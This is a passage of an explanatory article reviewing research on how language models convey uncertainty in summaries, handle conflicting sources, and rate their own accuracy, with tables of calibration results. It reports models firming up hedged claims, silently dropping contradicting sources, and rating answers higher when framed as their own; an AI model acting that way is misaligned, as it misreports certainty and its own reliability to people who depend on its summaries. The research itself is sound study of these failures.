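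These assistants were searching the web for answers, and the broadcasters were judging how software handled their own journalism, so the rate does not transfer directly to summaries of documents that users supply. "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" was among the questions that gave the most trouble, with significant problems other than sourcing in 40% of answers, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Attribution matters most where people disagree, because a summariser that omits it there in effect takes a side.

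### Can models tell how certain a finding is?

A model might make a claim firmer because it can't judge how well supported the claim is. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, offer a way to test this. Their authors label many statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) hid the labels on 300 of these statements and asked models to restore them.

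The best model without internet access, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts' confidence rating for 48.7% of the IPCC statements. Guessing would get 25%, and three college-educated people with no training in climate science got 36.2%. A much smaller and older type of model got 53.7% after training on thousands of other IPCC statements. Most models rated the statements as more certain than the experts had, and the errors were concentrated among statements with low and medium confidence, where a summary most needs to convey doubt accurately. Letting a model reason for longer made its ratings more confident, but beyond a modest amount it did not make them more accurate.

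With a search engine, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models need access to evidence more than they need time to reason. This may be too generous, because the IPCC reports are public and a search can find the exact sentence with its confidence label. The result shows that a model can look up an expert judgement, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence that a model can weigh the research and reach the same judgement itself.

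A summariser rarely has to do anything so hard. When a report says "medium confidence", a faithful summary needs only to repeat it. Knowledge of the field matters more when the doubt is implicit, as in a wide confidence interval or a small sample, and the climate results are a reason for caution in those cases. They do not explain why models change explicit hedges. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already agree with. They asked the models for their views on the scientific findings and found no meaningful link between those views and whether the models strengthened or weakened the claims. Another possible explanation is habits learned in training.

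Failure to notice hedges does not fully explain why models change the certainty of claims. In the news-rewriting test, GPT-5.4 mini changed the certainty of 39.5% of the findings it was given, as judged by GPT-5.4 mini itself. Yet when asked which of two texts sounds more certain, the model agrees with the average reader better than most individual readers do.

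## What happens when the sources disagree

In a worked example from *Attributable by Construction* (2026), several news reports describe a drug recall. One reports the company's explanation that an impurity came from an outside solvent supplier. Another reports that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. A language model's summary mentioned the solvent supplier and left out the Ohio plant, a fault the paper calls a "silently resolved conflict". Adding "according to the company" would restore the lost attribution, but readers still wouldn't know that the FDA disagreed.

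An ordinary faithfulness check would pass this summary. Such checks split a summary into claims and look for support in the documents, which they treat as a single body of text. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConflictScore* that a claim can then count as supported if any document supports it, even when another contradicts it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that fact-checking systems typically assume the documents agree, which would make one piece of evidence enough.

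A summary can therefore score well on faithfulness while relying mostly on one document. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each document's contribution to a summary by measuring how much more predictable the summary's wording becomes when a separate model can see that document. It converts the contributions into an imbalance score, from 0 if all documents contribute equally to 100 if only one contributes. When GPT-OSS 20B summarised documents with opposing views on political and social questions, its summaries were 92.5% faithful but had an imbalance score of 34.5, which for two documents would mean a split of about 67 to 33. An even split is not always the fairest, since one document may contain better evidence.

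### Counting contested claims

ConflictScore is a measure that Liu and colleagues designed to catch this problem. A language model first splits the answer into claims. It then compares each claim with each document separately, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is contested if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores follow from the labels:

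Count score = contested claims / all claims

Ratio score = average over all claims of [contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)]

Lower is better for both scores. In the paper's main example, an answer contains six claims, each supported by at least one document, so an ordinary check gives it a perfect 1.0. Four of the six are contested, so the count score is 4/6, or 0.67. The ratio score is 0.38. The two uncontested claims have no contradicting documents and add nothing to the ratio score, so the average for the four contested claims must be 0.57 (6 × 0.38 / 4). This means that, on average, slightly more than half of the relevant documents contradicted the answer on those four claims.

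A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it, which rewards answers that mention exceptions. When Liu and colleagues asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether everybody should get vaccinated, it replied that this was strongly recommended for everyone, although some of the pages it had found described medical exceptions. A claim that vaccination is recommended for most people, with exceptions for severe allergies, would have had support both from those pages and from the ones that recommended it for everyone. The count score misses claims that every document contradicts, because a claim with no support does not count as contested, so an ordinary faithfulness check is still necessary.

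Liu and colleagues then took 100 controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and web pages that gave conflicting answers. Three models used those pages to write a three-paragraph report on the subject of each question. One prompt didn't mention conflict, a second advised the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules about hedging, attributing information and noting disagreements. The table shows the average share of claims that were contested.

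| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief advice | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half the claims were contested whatever the prompt. That figure may overstate the problem, partly because the researchers chose questions on which the pages disagreed. The scoring can also penalise a report for presenting both sides. If a report says "One study found a benefit. Another found none", the model that splits it into claims may produce two, each contradicted by a document. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the detailed rules, which ask for attribution, did no better than the brief advice. The test therefore can't show how many reports hid a disagreement, or whether the prompts failed.

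The ratio scores, between 0.14 and 0.19, imply that contradicting pages made up no more than about a third of the relevant pages for the average contested claim. The reports seem to have favoured whichever view more of the pages supported.

### Recognising a conflict and reporting it

Models are much better at recognising contested claims when that is their only task. Liu and colleagues used existing collections to assemble ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with accompanying documents. The documents conflict over 1,280 of the claims. When the models labelled one document at a time, as in ConflictScore, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly classified 93.5% of the claims as contested or uncontested, Claude Haiku 4.5 93.1% and GPT-5.4 mini 92.8%. The true figures may be a little higher, because 28 of the 50 errors the researchers inspected came from mistakes in the data. Another 11 involved documents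 that contradicted themselves, which fits the finding in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) that models detect contradictions between two documents more easily than within one.

When labelling claims, GPT-5.4 mini recognised 97% of the contested ones in the collection that supplied the report questions, yet about half the claims in its own reports were contested. This suggests that the reports' one-sided claims don't come from a basic inability to recognise contradictions. But labelling is far easier than writing a report, because the model sees one claim and one document at a time, and a fixed rule combines the labels. Liu and colleagues say that showing a model all the documents at once often makes its labels less accurate, because it merges or overlooks contradictory details. A model writing a report has to work from many documents at once, and it isn't asked to judge each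 claim. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the model missed the conflicts or detected them and left them out.

Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish conflicting sets of documents from consistent ones using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. For most types of conflict, the AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle and later stages of processing. The activations therefore contained information about the conflict, but this doesn't establish that the model uses it when writing.

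Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested omission more directly. They inserted two contradictory sentences into a collection of real news articles. One might name John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of an invented band, Cinderfax, while the other named John Ashwren. They asked 12 models who the vocalist was. With about 1,000 words of text, no model gave both names in more than 35 of 3,000 answers, and GPT-5.2 did so in only two. The results were similar with 25,000 words, except that some models often found neither name.

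The prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name", which leaves little room for reporting a disagreement. When the researchers removed that sentence, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 answers on the short texts, or 37%, and the smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 12%. The instruction therefore explains a good part of GPT-5.2's failure to report the disagreement, but most of its answers still gave one name without mentioning the other. The models also ran with the lowest reasoning effort available, and more might help. Östling and Kurfalı cite earlier work in which leading models found about 60% of inserted contradictions when told to look for them.

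### Which source the model follows

When a model gives only one version, its choice can depend on things that have little to do with which source is right. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven small open models a list of measurements and a written description that pointed to opposite conclusions about whether a risk would be high or low, and required them to pick one. If one source was more recent, the models generally followed it, which was correct in this test. If one source was marked as corrupted or had half its values missing, they were less consistent in following the other, which was always right. When a forecasting tool contradicted the evidence in front of them, several models followed the tool almost every time if its forecast came last.

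The data were artificial, and the models could not answer that the sources disagreed. The comparison between recency and reliability also depends on how the test signalled each. A list with half its values missing can still show a clear trend, so relying on it is less careless than relying on a discredited witness.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which also used artificial conflicts, found that models consistently prefer sources with higher presumed credibility. However, repeating a claim could reverse that preference, and prompting did not fully correct this. Repetition is a poor guide to truth in news articles, because five outlets may have copied the same agency report.

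The order of the documents also matters, but the studies found opposite effects. When models chose between two answers, Carletti and colleagues found that the later source usually had more influence. Yang and colleagues found that summaries of several documents relied too heavily on the first. The effect was strongest when Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents about different people or things with the same name. The first document contributed 69% on average, compared with an equal share of roughly a third. The difference in tasks may explain the contradiction. In either case, a user who uploads the same files in another order could get a different account of the evidence.

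The language of the sources had a smaller effect. In Östling and Kurfalı's test, models tended to favour a statement in Chinese, English, German or Turkish over a conflicting one in Russian, but language determined their choice in at most about a tenth of cases.

The form of the evidence can matter more. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) paired text passages with entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as short statements such as "Rome – located in – Italy". On simple questions, GPT-5.1 scored 90 out of 100 when the two agreed, 68 when the text was false and 47 when the database entries were false. Asking models to reason step by step could shift their preference towards the text. To score well, a model must pick the true answer and discard the other, but little in the material shows which is true, so the model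 has to rely mainly on what it already knows. A summariser would do better to report both answers.

### When choosing one side is right

Reporting both sides is sometimes a mistake. For example, a summary that presents last year's figure and this year's as rival views is misleading, even though both are in the sources. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had experts examine the web pages returned by searches for 458 questions and sort the results into five categories, each calling for a different response.

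| Relation between the sources | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly |
| Different answers that can all be true | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine them, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
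| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest answer, and perhaps mention the older ones |
| False information | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the false source |

The sources supported 96% of the factual sentences in answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning. But the model handled only 36% of the conflicting-opinion questions as expected, and when it failed, it typically gave one view or strongly favoured it. When the researchers told it which type of conflict it faced, it handled 88% of these questions as expected. On the other questions, its errors often came from hedging or offering several answers when the sources agreed or when some were just old. Telling the model to be balanced on every question could make those errors worse.

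The 36% figure depends heavily on the grader. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on most of the same questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning and its own version of the automatic grader. In this test, the model handled conflicting opinions as expected in 82% of answers without knowing the type of conflict, and in 97% when it knew. Both studies found that knowing the type helps, but it remains unclear how badly models do without it.

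In practice nobody supplies the type, so the model has to work it out. The best model that Khatri and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified it correctly 70% of the time. Removing the publication dates did not significantly change any model's accuracy. The models apparently recognise old pages by their content, such as the words "former" or "as of", so they could mistake an old page without such phrases for a current one. Carletti and colleagues found that models follow the more recent source, which is compatible with this result because their test supplied explicit timestamps and few other clues to age.

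A single false source is harder to detect. For 96 questions on which the pages agreed, Khatri and colleagues rewrote one page in each set to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these sets as containing misinformation and 28% as having no conflict.

Disputes over facts and disputes over interpretation need different treatment. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of how accounts of history diverge, gives the example of one source claiming 15,000 casualties and another claiming 1,500. Averaging them gives 8,250, which neither source supports. The paper recommends reporting the discrepancy, but warns against "false balance" when one account is demonstrably pseudohistorical. Whether a war was justified is a question of interpretation, so a summary can only attribute each answer to those who hold it.

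A summariser that prefers one source should usually still mention the other and explain its preference. If it misidentifies the type of conflict three times in ten, it will sometimes dismiss a current disagreement as outdated information, and readers can't correct an omission they don't know about. Writing "38 countries, though an older page lists 32" instead of "38 countries" adds only a few words and lets readers check whether the older page is out of date.

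## Asking a model to rate its own accuracy

A reader who suspects that a summary sounds more certain than its source can ask the model to rate the summary's accuracy. The rating depends on how the reader words the request, how hard the task is, and whether the conversation presents the text as the model's own work. Most of the evidence comes from questions with one right answer, and only some of it applies to summaries.

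### Four ways to ask

Suppose a chest X-ray report reads "Opacity may represent pneumonia; atelectasis cannot be excluded. Small left pleural effusion." and a model summarises it as "Pneumonia with a small left pleural effusion." The table shows hypothetical responses to four different requests.

| Request | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Give a percentage along with the summary | 90% |
| Choose a phrase from "very low" to "very high" | "High", which converts to 83% |
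| Look at the finished summary and say whether it is true | 88% probability on the word "true" |
| Score each claim | Pneumonia 85%, left effusion 98% |

A prompt that asks for a percentage can be very short. One in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (2026) asks only for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". If the model answers with a phrase instead, researchers have to convert it into a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer seven phrases and space them evenly from 0 to 1, so "high" becomes 0.83. They chose this spacing themselves, and a model's "high" may not mean 83%.

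The third method, P(True), in its original form requires software that reveals token probabilities. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a second request in which the model types a number. P(True) results from different studies may therefore come from different measurements.

Scoring claims separately requires splitting the text first. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) requires each claim to make a single assertion that is clear without the rest of the text. *LoVeC* (2025) scores whole sentences instead, which avoids the splitting and is easier for readers to interpret. But the X-ray summary is a single sentence, so its score would combine the doubtful pneumonia with the definite effusion.

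Only the claim scores show that the pneumonia claim is the weaker part of the summary. None of the four requests specifies whether "correct" means that the summary matches the report or that it matches the patient's actual condition. None of them returns a score for atelectasis either, because the summary doesn't mention it.

Small changes in wording can also change the confidence a model reports. Meyer and colleagues kept 99 trivia answers fixed and asked again for confidence in two equivalent ways, as the probability that the answer was right and as the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. Scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed the 80% line. In an office that sends every answer scored below 80% to a human checker, rephrasing the prompt could therefore change whether up to one answer in eleven gets checked.

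### A bias towards the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They first measured confidence from the probabilities each model gave the answer letters A to D, without asking the model to rate its own confidence.

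| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated, with the average expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.06 to 0.22. Post-training accounts for 0.13 of that rise. The other 0.03 comes from the chat format, which labels each part of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's.

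The researchers then asked the models directly how confident they were in each of the four options. After post-training, the models' average ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.29 with P(True), from 0.34 to 0.50 with phrases, and from 0.39 to 0.61 with percentages. These figures are high partly because the models rated every option, and three of the four are always wrong. The right average confidence is therefore 25%, and a model that rated every option at 86% would have an ECE of 0.61. Most tests ask only about the answer the model chose, which is right far more often. Still, the four ratings for a question should add up to 100%, and when the options appeared as the model's own answers, they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

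That total fell when the same options appeared in the user's part of the conversation. Across the six models, confidence in an answer was higher when it was presented as the model's own, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. The gap varied widely between models. With phrases, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was 8 points with P(True), 11 with percentages and 22 with phrases.

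An answer counted as the model's own if it appeared in the assistant's turn. The researchers placed all four options there, one at a time, so the models were mostly rating answers they would not have given. The effect therefore comes from how the conversation labels the answer and does not require the model to have produced it. The percentage prompts also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the label may not be the only cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, but they did not test this. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers.

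Attributing the answer to the user reduced the average ECE by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. Because three of the four options were wrong, anything that lowers every confidence rating will reduce ECE. The reductions were smaller (0.06, 0.15 and 0.18) in a version of the test without listed options. The benefit also appeared on school maths problems and on questions that invite common misconceptions. The study measured ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC, so we don't know whether the change makes wrong answers easier to find or just lowers every rating.

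For a summary, the equivalent is to open a new conversation, paste in the source and the summary, and ask whether "the summary" is accurate rather than "your summary". This takes little effort and is worth doing. However, the researchers tested only questions with objective answers and leave open whether the same bias affects longer writing.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

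Overconfidence varies between sets of questions, so it can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions, having registered their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But on two of the easier sets, science trivia and reading comprehension from the SAT (a US college entrance exam), every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right.

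These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model learns a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. For a guess of k years, a margin of r years and a person who has already reached age a, it is:

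P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Sᵢ is the chance that someone aged a survives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age. A model can therefore be scored against a known probability instead of a single hit or miss. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, because nobody can know exactly when a particular person will die. LifeEval is therefore a better parallel to uncertain evidence than a trivia quiz.

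With a margin of one year, the models' reported confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, reported confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the chance of success rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can occur without a general tendency to overconfidence, because any confidence score that responds too weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. The overall gap of nine points therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a test with more easy questions would have produced a smaller gap, or none.

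Reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, a difference the average doesn't show. Five models marketed as reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, and their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probability. The figures for six ordinary chat models were 0.150 and 0.48. Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, reported about 80% confidence on average when its chance of success was 53%, and hardly changed its ratings as the task became harder. The life tables are public, so some models may have learned them in training, which would help them guess the ages and might explain part of the reasoning models' good calibration.

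One of the other sets is closer to checking a summary. The models received a short passage, a question and a ready-made answer, and rated the answer. Just over half of the answers were right, and the models were overconfident. They did better in the SAT test, where they answered questions about a passage themselves. However, the ready-made answers included falsehoods meant to sound plausible, so the comparison does not prove that checking a text is harder than producing one.

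The problem is smaller in newer models but has not gone away. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range Anthropic model, was the best calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On MMMU-Pro, which includes questions about images, all eight models were overconfident on average. Sonnet 5 was overconfident by 10.1 points and the worst model was overconfident by 59.6 points. Sonnet 5's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.108. Sonnet 5 is the newest model for which these studies give separate figures, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models now in use.

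### Why studies disagree

Two recent studies reached opposite results on discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Meyer and colleagues found that self-reported confidence ranked trivia answers almost perfectly. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that the ranking was reversed, with models reporting the highest confidence in fabricated answers.

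| | Meyer and colleagues | Mason and Anand |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Questions | 100 trivia questions with known answers | 200 questions, half of them unanswerable |
| Wrong answers | 9 and 8 | About 24% |
| AUROC | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.36 |

Model size matters. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. This can't fully explain Mason and Anand's results, because a score that never changes has an AUROC of 0.5, and theirs were well below that.

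The questions are a more likely cause. Many asked about things that do not exist, such as a syndrome with an invented name or a conference talk that never took place. A model that accepts the premise can give a fluent, detailed answer, and confidence was highest on these questions. The scoring may also have contributed. Refusing to answer an unanswerable question counted as correct, and the models were correct 75.8% of the time in the main experiment. Since only half the questions had answers, at least a third of the correct responses must have been refusals. If the models gave "I don't know" a low confidence rating, those correct responses would lower the AUROC even if the models were not especially confident in falsehoods.

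The main weakness of Meyer and colleagues' result is that it depends on so few errors. If DeepSeek Flash had made one more mistake and rated it above all its right answers, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.96 to 0.86. The researchers also checked by hand every answer that the official key marked wrong, and found that several were right. Correcting these was sensible, since a right answer marked wrong looks exactly like an overconfident error. But they did not check the answers marked right, so any wrong answers among them remained uncorrected.

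Larger studies have found results between these two, mostly closer to the favourable one. Godoy (2025), in *Alvorada-Bench*, put 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams to 20 models, which rated their confidence from 0 to 10. More than 90% of the answers with the highest confidence were right, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell. The exams are public, so the models may have seen some of the questions and answers before. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models predicted their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All of them overestimated it, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed.

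A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be badly wrong when the model is poor at the task. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel describes an experiment in which Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. People in the same study lowered their estimates after doing the tasks, but the chatbots tended not to. The study ran for two years and used model versions that are now old.

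The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks from the AUROC figures. Self-reports are most useful when a capable model answers ordinary, answerable questions, and least useful when the model is small, the task is too hard for it, or the question contains a false assumption. False assumptions are a particular danger for summaries, because a request such as "summarise the evidence that this drug works" assumes that such evidence exists, and the documents may contain none.

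### What carries over to summaries

A summariser has an advantage over a model answering from memory because it can read the source. Mason and Anand prove that a model that sees only a question cannot always be honest. If asked what a certain Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study found, it must respond the same way whether or not the study exists, even though it should answer if the study exists and refuse if it doesn't. This proof does not apply to whether a summary matches a document the model can read. Mason and Anand have another argument for models that do see documents, but it assumes that checking takes more resources than the supervisor has. That assumption is plausible for 300 legal filings but much less so for a one-page X-ray report.

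The hard-easy effect probably carries over to summaries, though nobody appears to have measured it there. Most claims in a summary are easy to compare with the source, but the comparison is harder when the source is tentative or the documents conflict. A model whose confidence falls too little as difficulty rises would be overconfident on those harder claims. Lacombe and colleagues' test on climate statements fits this expectation, since the models' ratings were furthest above the experts' where the experts had low or medium confidence.

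There is little direct evidence on how well models rate their own summaries. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared the scores models gave their own summaries with the average scores from other evaluators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than the other evaluators did, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower, so models do not always favour their own work. Because the models rated quality rather than estimating the probability that they were right, these scores can show bias but not calibration.

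Meyer and colleagues came closer with a test of longer text. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia, without seeing the confidence scores. The articles supported 83 of the 100 claims and contradicted five. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, one of which scored at least 90%. A reader would be unlikely to check a claim marked 83%, though five errors are too few for a firm estimate.

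Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted the other 12 claims, so the researchers left them out of the calculation. That is reasonable for a biography written from memory, because the claims may be true. But they would be unfaithful in a summary of the Wikipedia articles, and counting them would raise the number of errors from five to 17. Automatic checking was unreliable. Sonnet 5 originally marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts when they checked by hand.

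More evidence exists on extraction, in which a model pulls specific facts out of documents. The results vary widely:

- In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a study of insurance files, experts agreed with more than 95% of the items scored above 0.85 and about 85% of those scored between 0.70 and 0.85. Informal phone transcripts received lower scores than formal medical letters, as they should.
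- In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), models decided which studies belonged in two literature reviews. Their confidence was poorly calibrated, and often worst for the models that found nearly all the relevant studies.
- In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), models graded students' answers. Self-reported confidence had a lower ECE than the alternatives, including agreement between repeated answers, but it was still 0.14 for larger models and 0.20 for smaller ones.
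- In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the models' certainty was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

The insurance result shows that scores can be useful when a form defines what to look for and each field has an answer an expert can confirm. Even there, about 60% of the disagreements with reviewers came from categories with unclear boundaries. A free-form summary has no fields and has this ambiguity throughout.

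#### Confidence without an answer key

Reviewing scientific papers is closer to summarising uncertain evidence. A reviewer reads a long document, makes many points and weighs them, and two good reviewers may disagree. At the large machine-learning conferences, reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 papers from two of these conferences and compared their ratings with those of the human reviewers. The table shows how often each confidence score occurred with the more detailed of two prompts.

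| Confidence | Human reviewers | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-5 | OpenReviewer | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 0.9% | 16.8% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 99.0% | 83.2% | 96.7% | 77.0% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 12.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.9% | 34.9% |

People chose one of the two lowest confidence scores in about 9% of their reviews, but the models almost never did, including OpenReviewer, which was trained on real reviews. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias with 12 models and 898 papers. Most of the models reported confidence about 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the human reviewers did, and this gap could persist even in models that gave the papers lower marks than people did.

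These comparisons don't prove that the models were wrong to be confident, because there is no answer key to show what the right level was. A human reviewer may choose 2 because the paper is outside their field, and a model trained on the literature of every field may have less reason to do so. The lack of variation is a more serious objection, because a score that is the same for 99% of papers can't help an editor decide which reviews to distrust. The scores also depended strongly on the prompt. With the other prompt, Qwen3.5's share of 5s for the same papers rose from 35% to 77%, while GPT-5 reported lower confidence, giving a 3 in 27% of its reviews instead of 3%.

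#### Scoring what is missing

Scoring each claim's confidence cannot reveal omissions, because the method extracts claims from the model's text and scores only those. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) reports a related problem in data extraction, where models that made a mistake were more likely to supply inaccurate data than to say wrongly that a paper did not report the data. Someone can check a wrong figure that appears on the page, but the reader of a summary has no sign that a finding is missing.

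Measuring omissions requires a list of what the text should contain. Żurawicki and colleagues split the human reviews into separate points and had another model check how many of them appeared in each AI review. On average, the AI reviews covered 89% of the strengths that people had noted but only 79% of the weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 missed 30% of the weaknesses, although it rated its confidence 4 out of 5 on practically every paper. GPT-5 missed only 7%, but it listed about ten weaknesses per paper, while people listed between five and six. A summariser can improve its coverage by listing more points only to a limited extent, because a summary has to leave things out.

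In the X-ray example, the report makes three points (possible pneumonia, possible atelectasis and a small effusion). The summary covers two of them, or only one if "pneumonia" is not a fair summary of "may represent pneumonia". Its two claim scores, 85% and 98%, average 91.5%. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated on both claims, the doctor would still not learn about the possible atelectasis.

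A user could ask separately whether anything important is missing, but then someone has to decide what is important. Atelectasis matters to a doctor choosing between antibiotics and another scan, and much less to a clerk recording that the X-ray was done. The human reviews in Żurawicki and colleagues' test are a reasonable reference list, but another group of reviewers would have produced a different one. A completeness percentage therefore has no fixed meaning until the user says who the summary is for and what they need to decide.

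## Other signals of doubt, and why ambiguity misleads them

Besides a model's own rating of its summary, software can use other signals to estimate whether the summary is right: the probabilities of its tokens, how often the model gives the same answer to the same request, or the numbers the model computes internally. On exam questions, these signals often separate right answers from wrong ones better than self-reported confidence does. They are less useful when the source is ambiguous, because a model can read an ambiguous sentence the same way every time.

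### Three signals and the access they need

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | One generated answer | The probability of the answer, or an average per token | Software that reveals token probabilities |
| Sampling agreement | Several answers to the same request | The share that agree, or a measure of how far their meanings spread | Permission and budget to run the model repeatedly |
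| Probe | The model's internal activations | An estimated probability that the answer is right | The model itself, plus marked examples for training |

Token probabilities are easiest to use on multiple-choice tests, where only the token for the answer letter matters. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Every model typically stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for its token probability. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 0.58 and 0.84. At the best token-probability cut-off, GPT-4o was right on 98% of the answers above it and 66% of those below, though choosing the cut-off on the same questions makes the result look slightly better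 than it is.

This test did not include Claude or Gemini because neither provided token probabilities at the time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 do not provide them either, so this signal is unavailable for many of the models people use.

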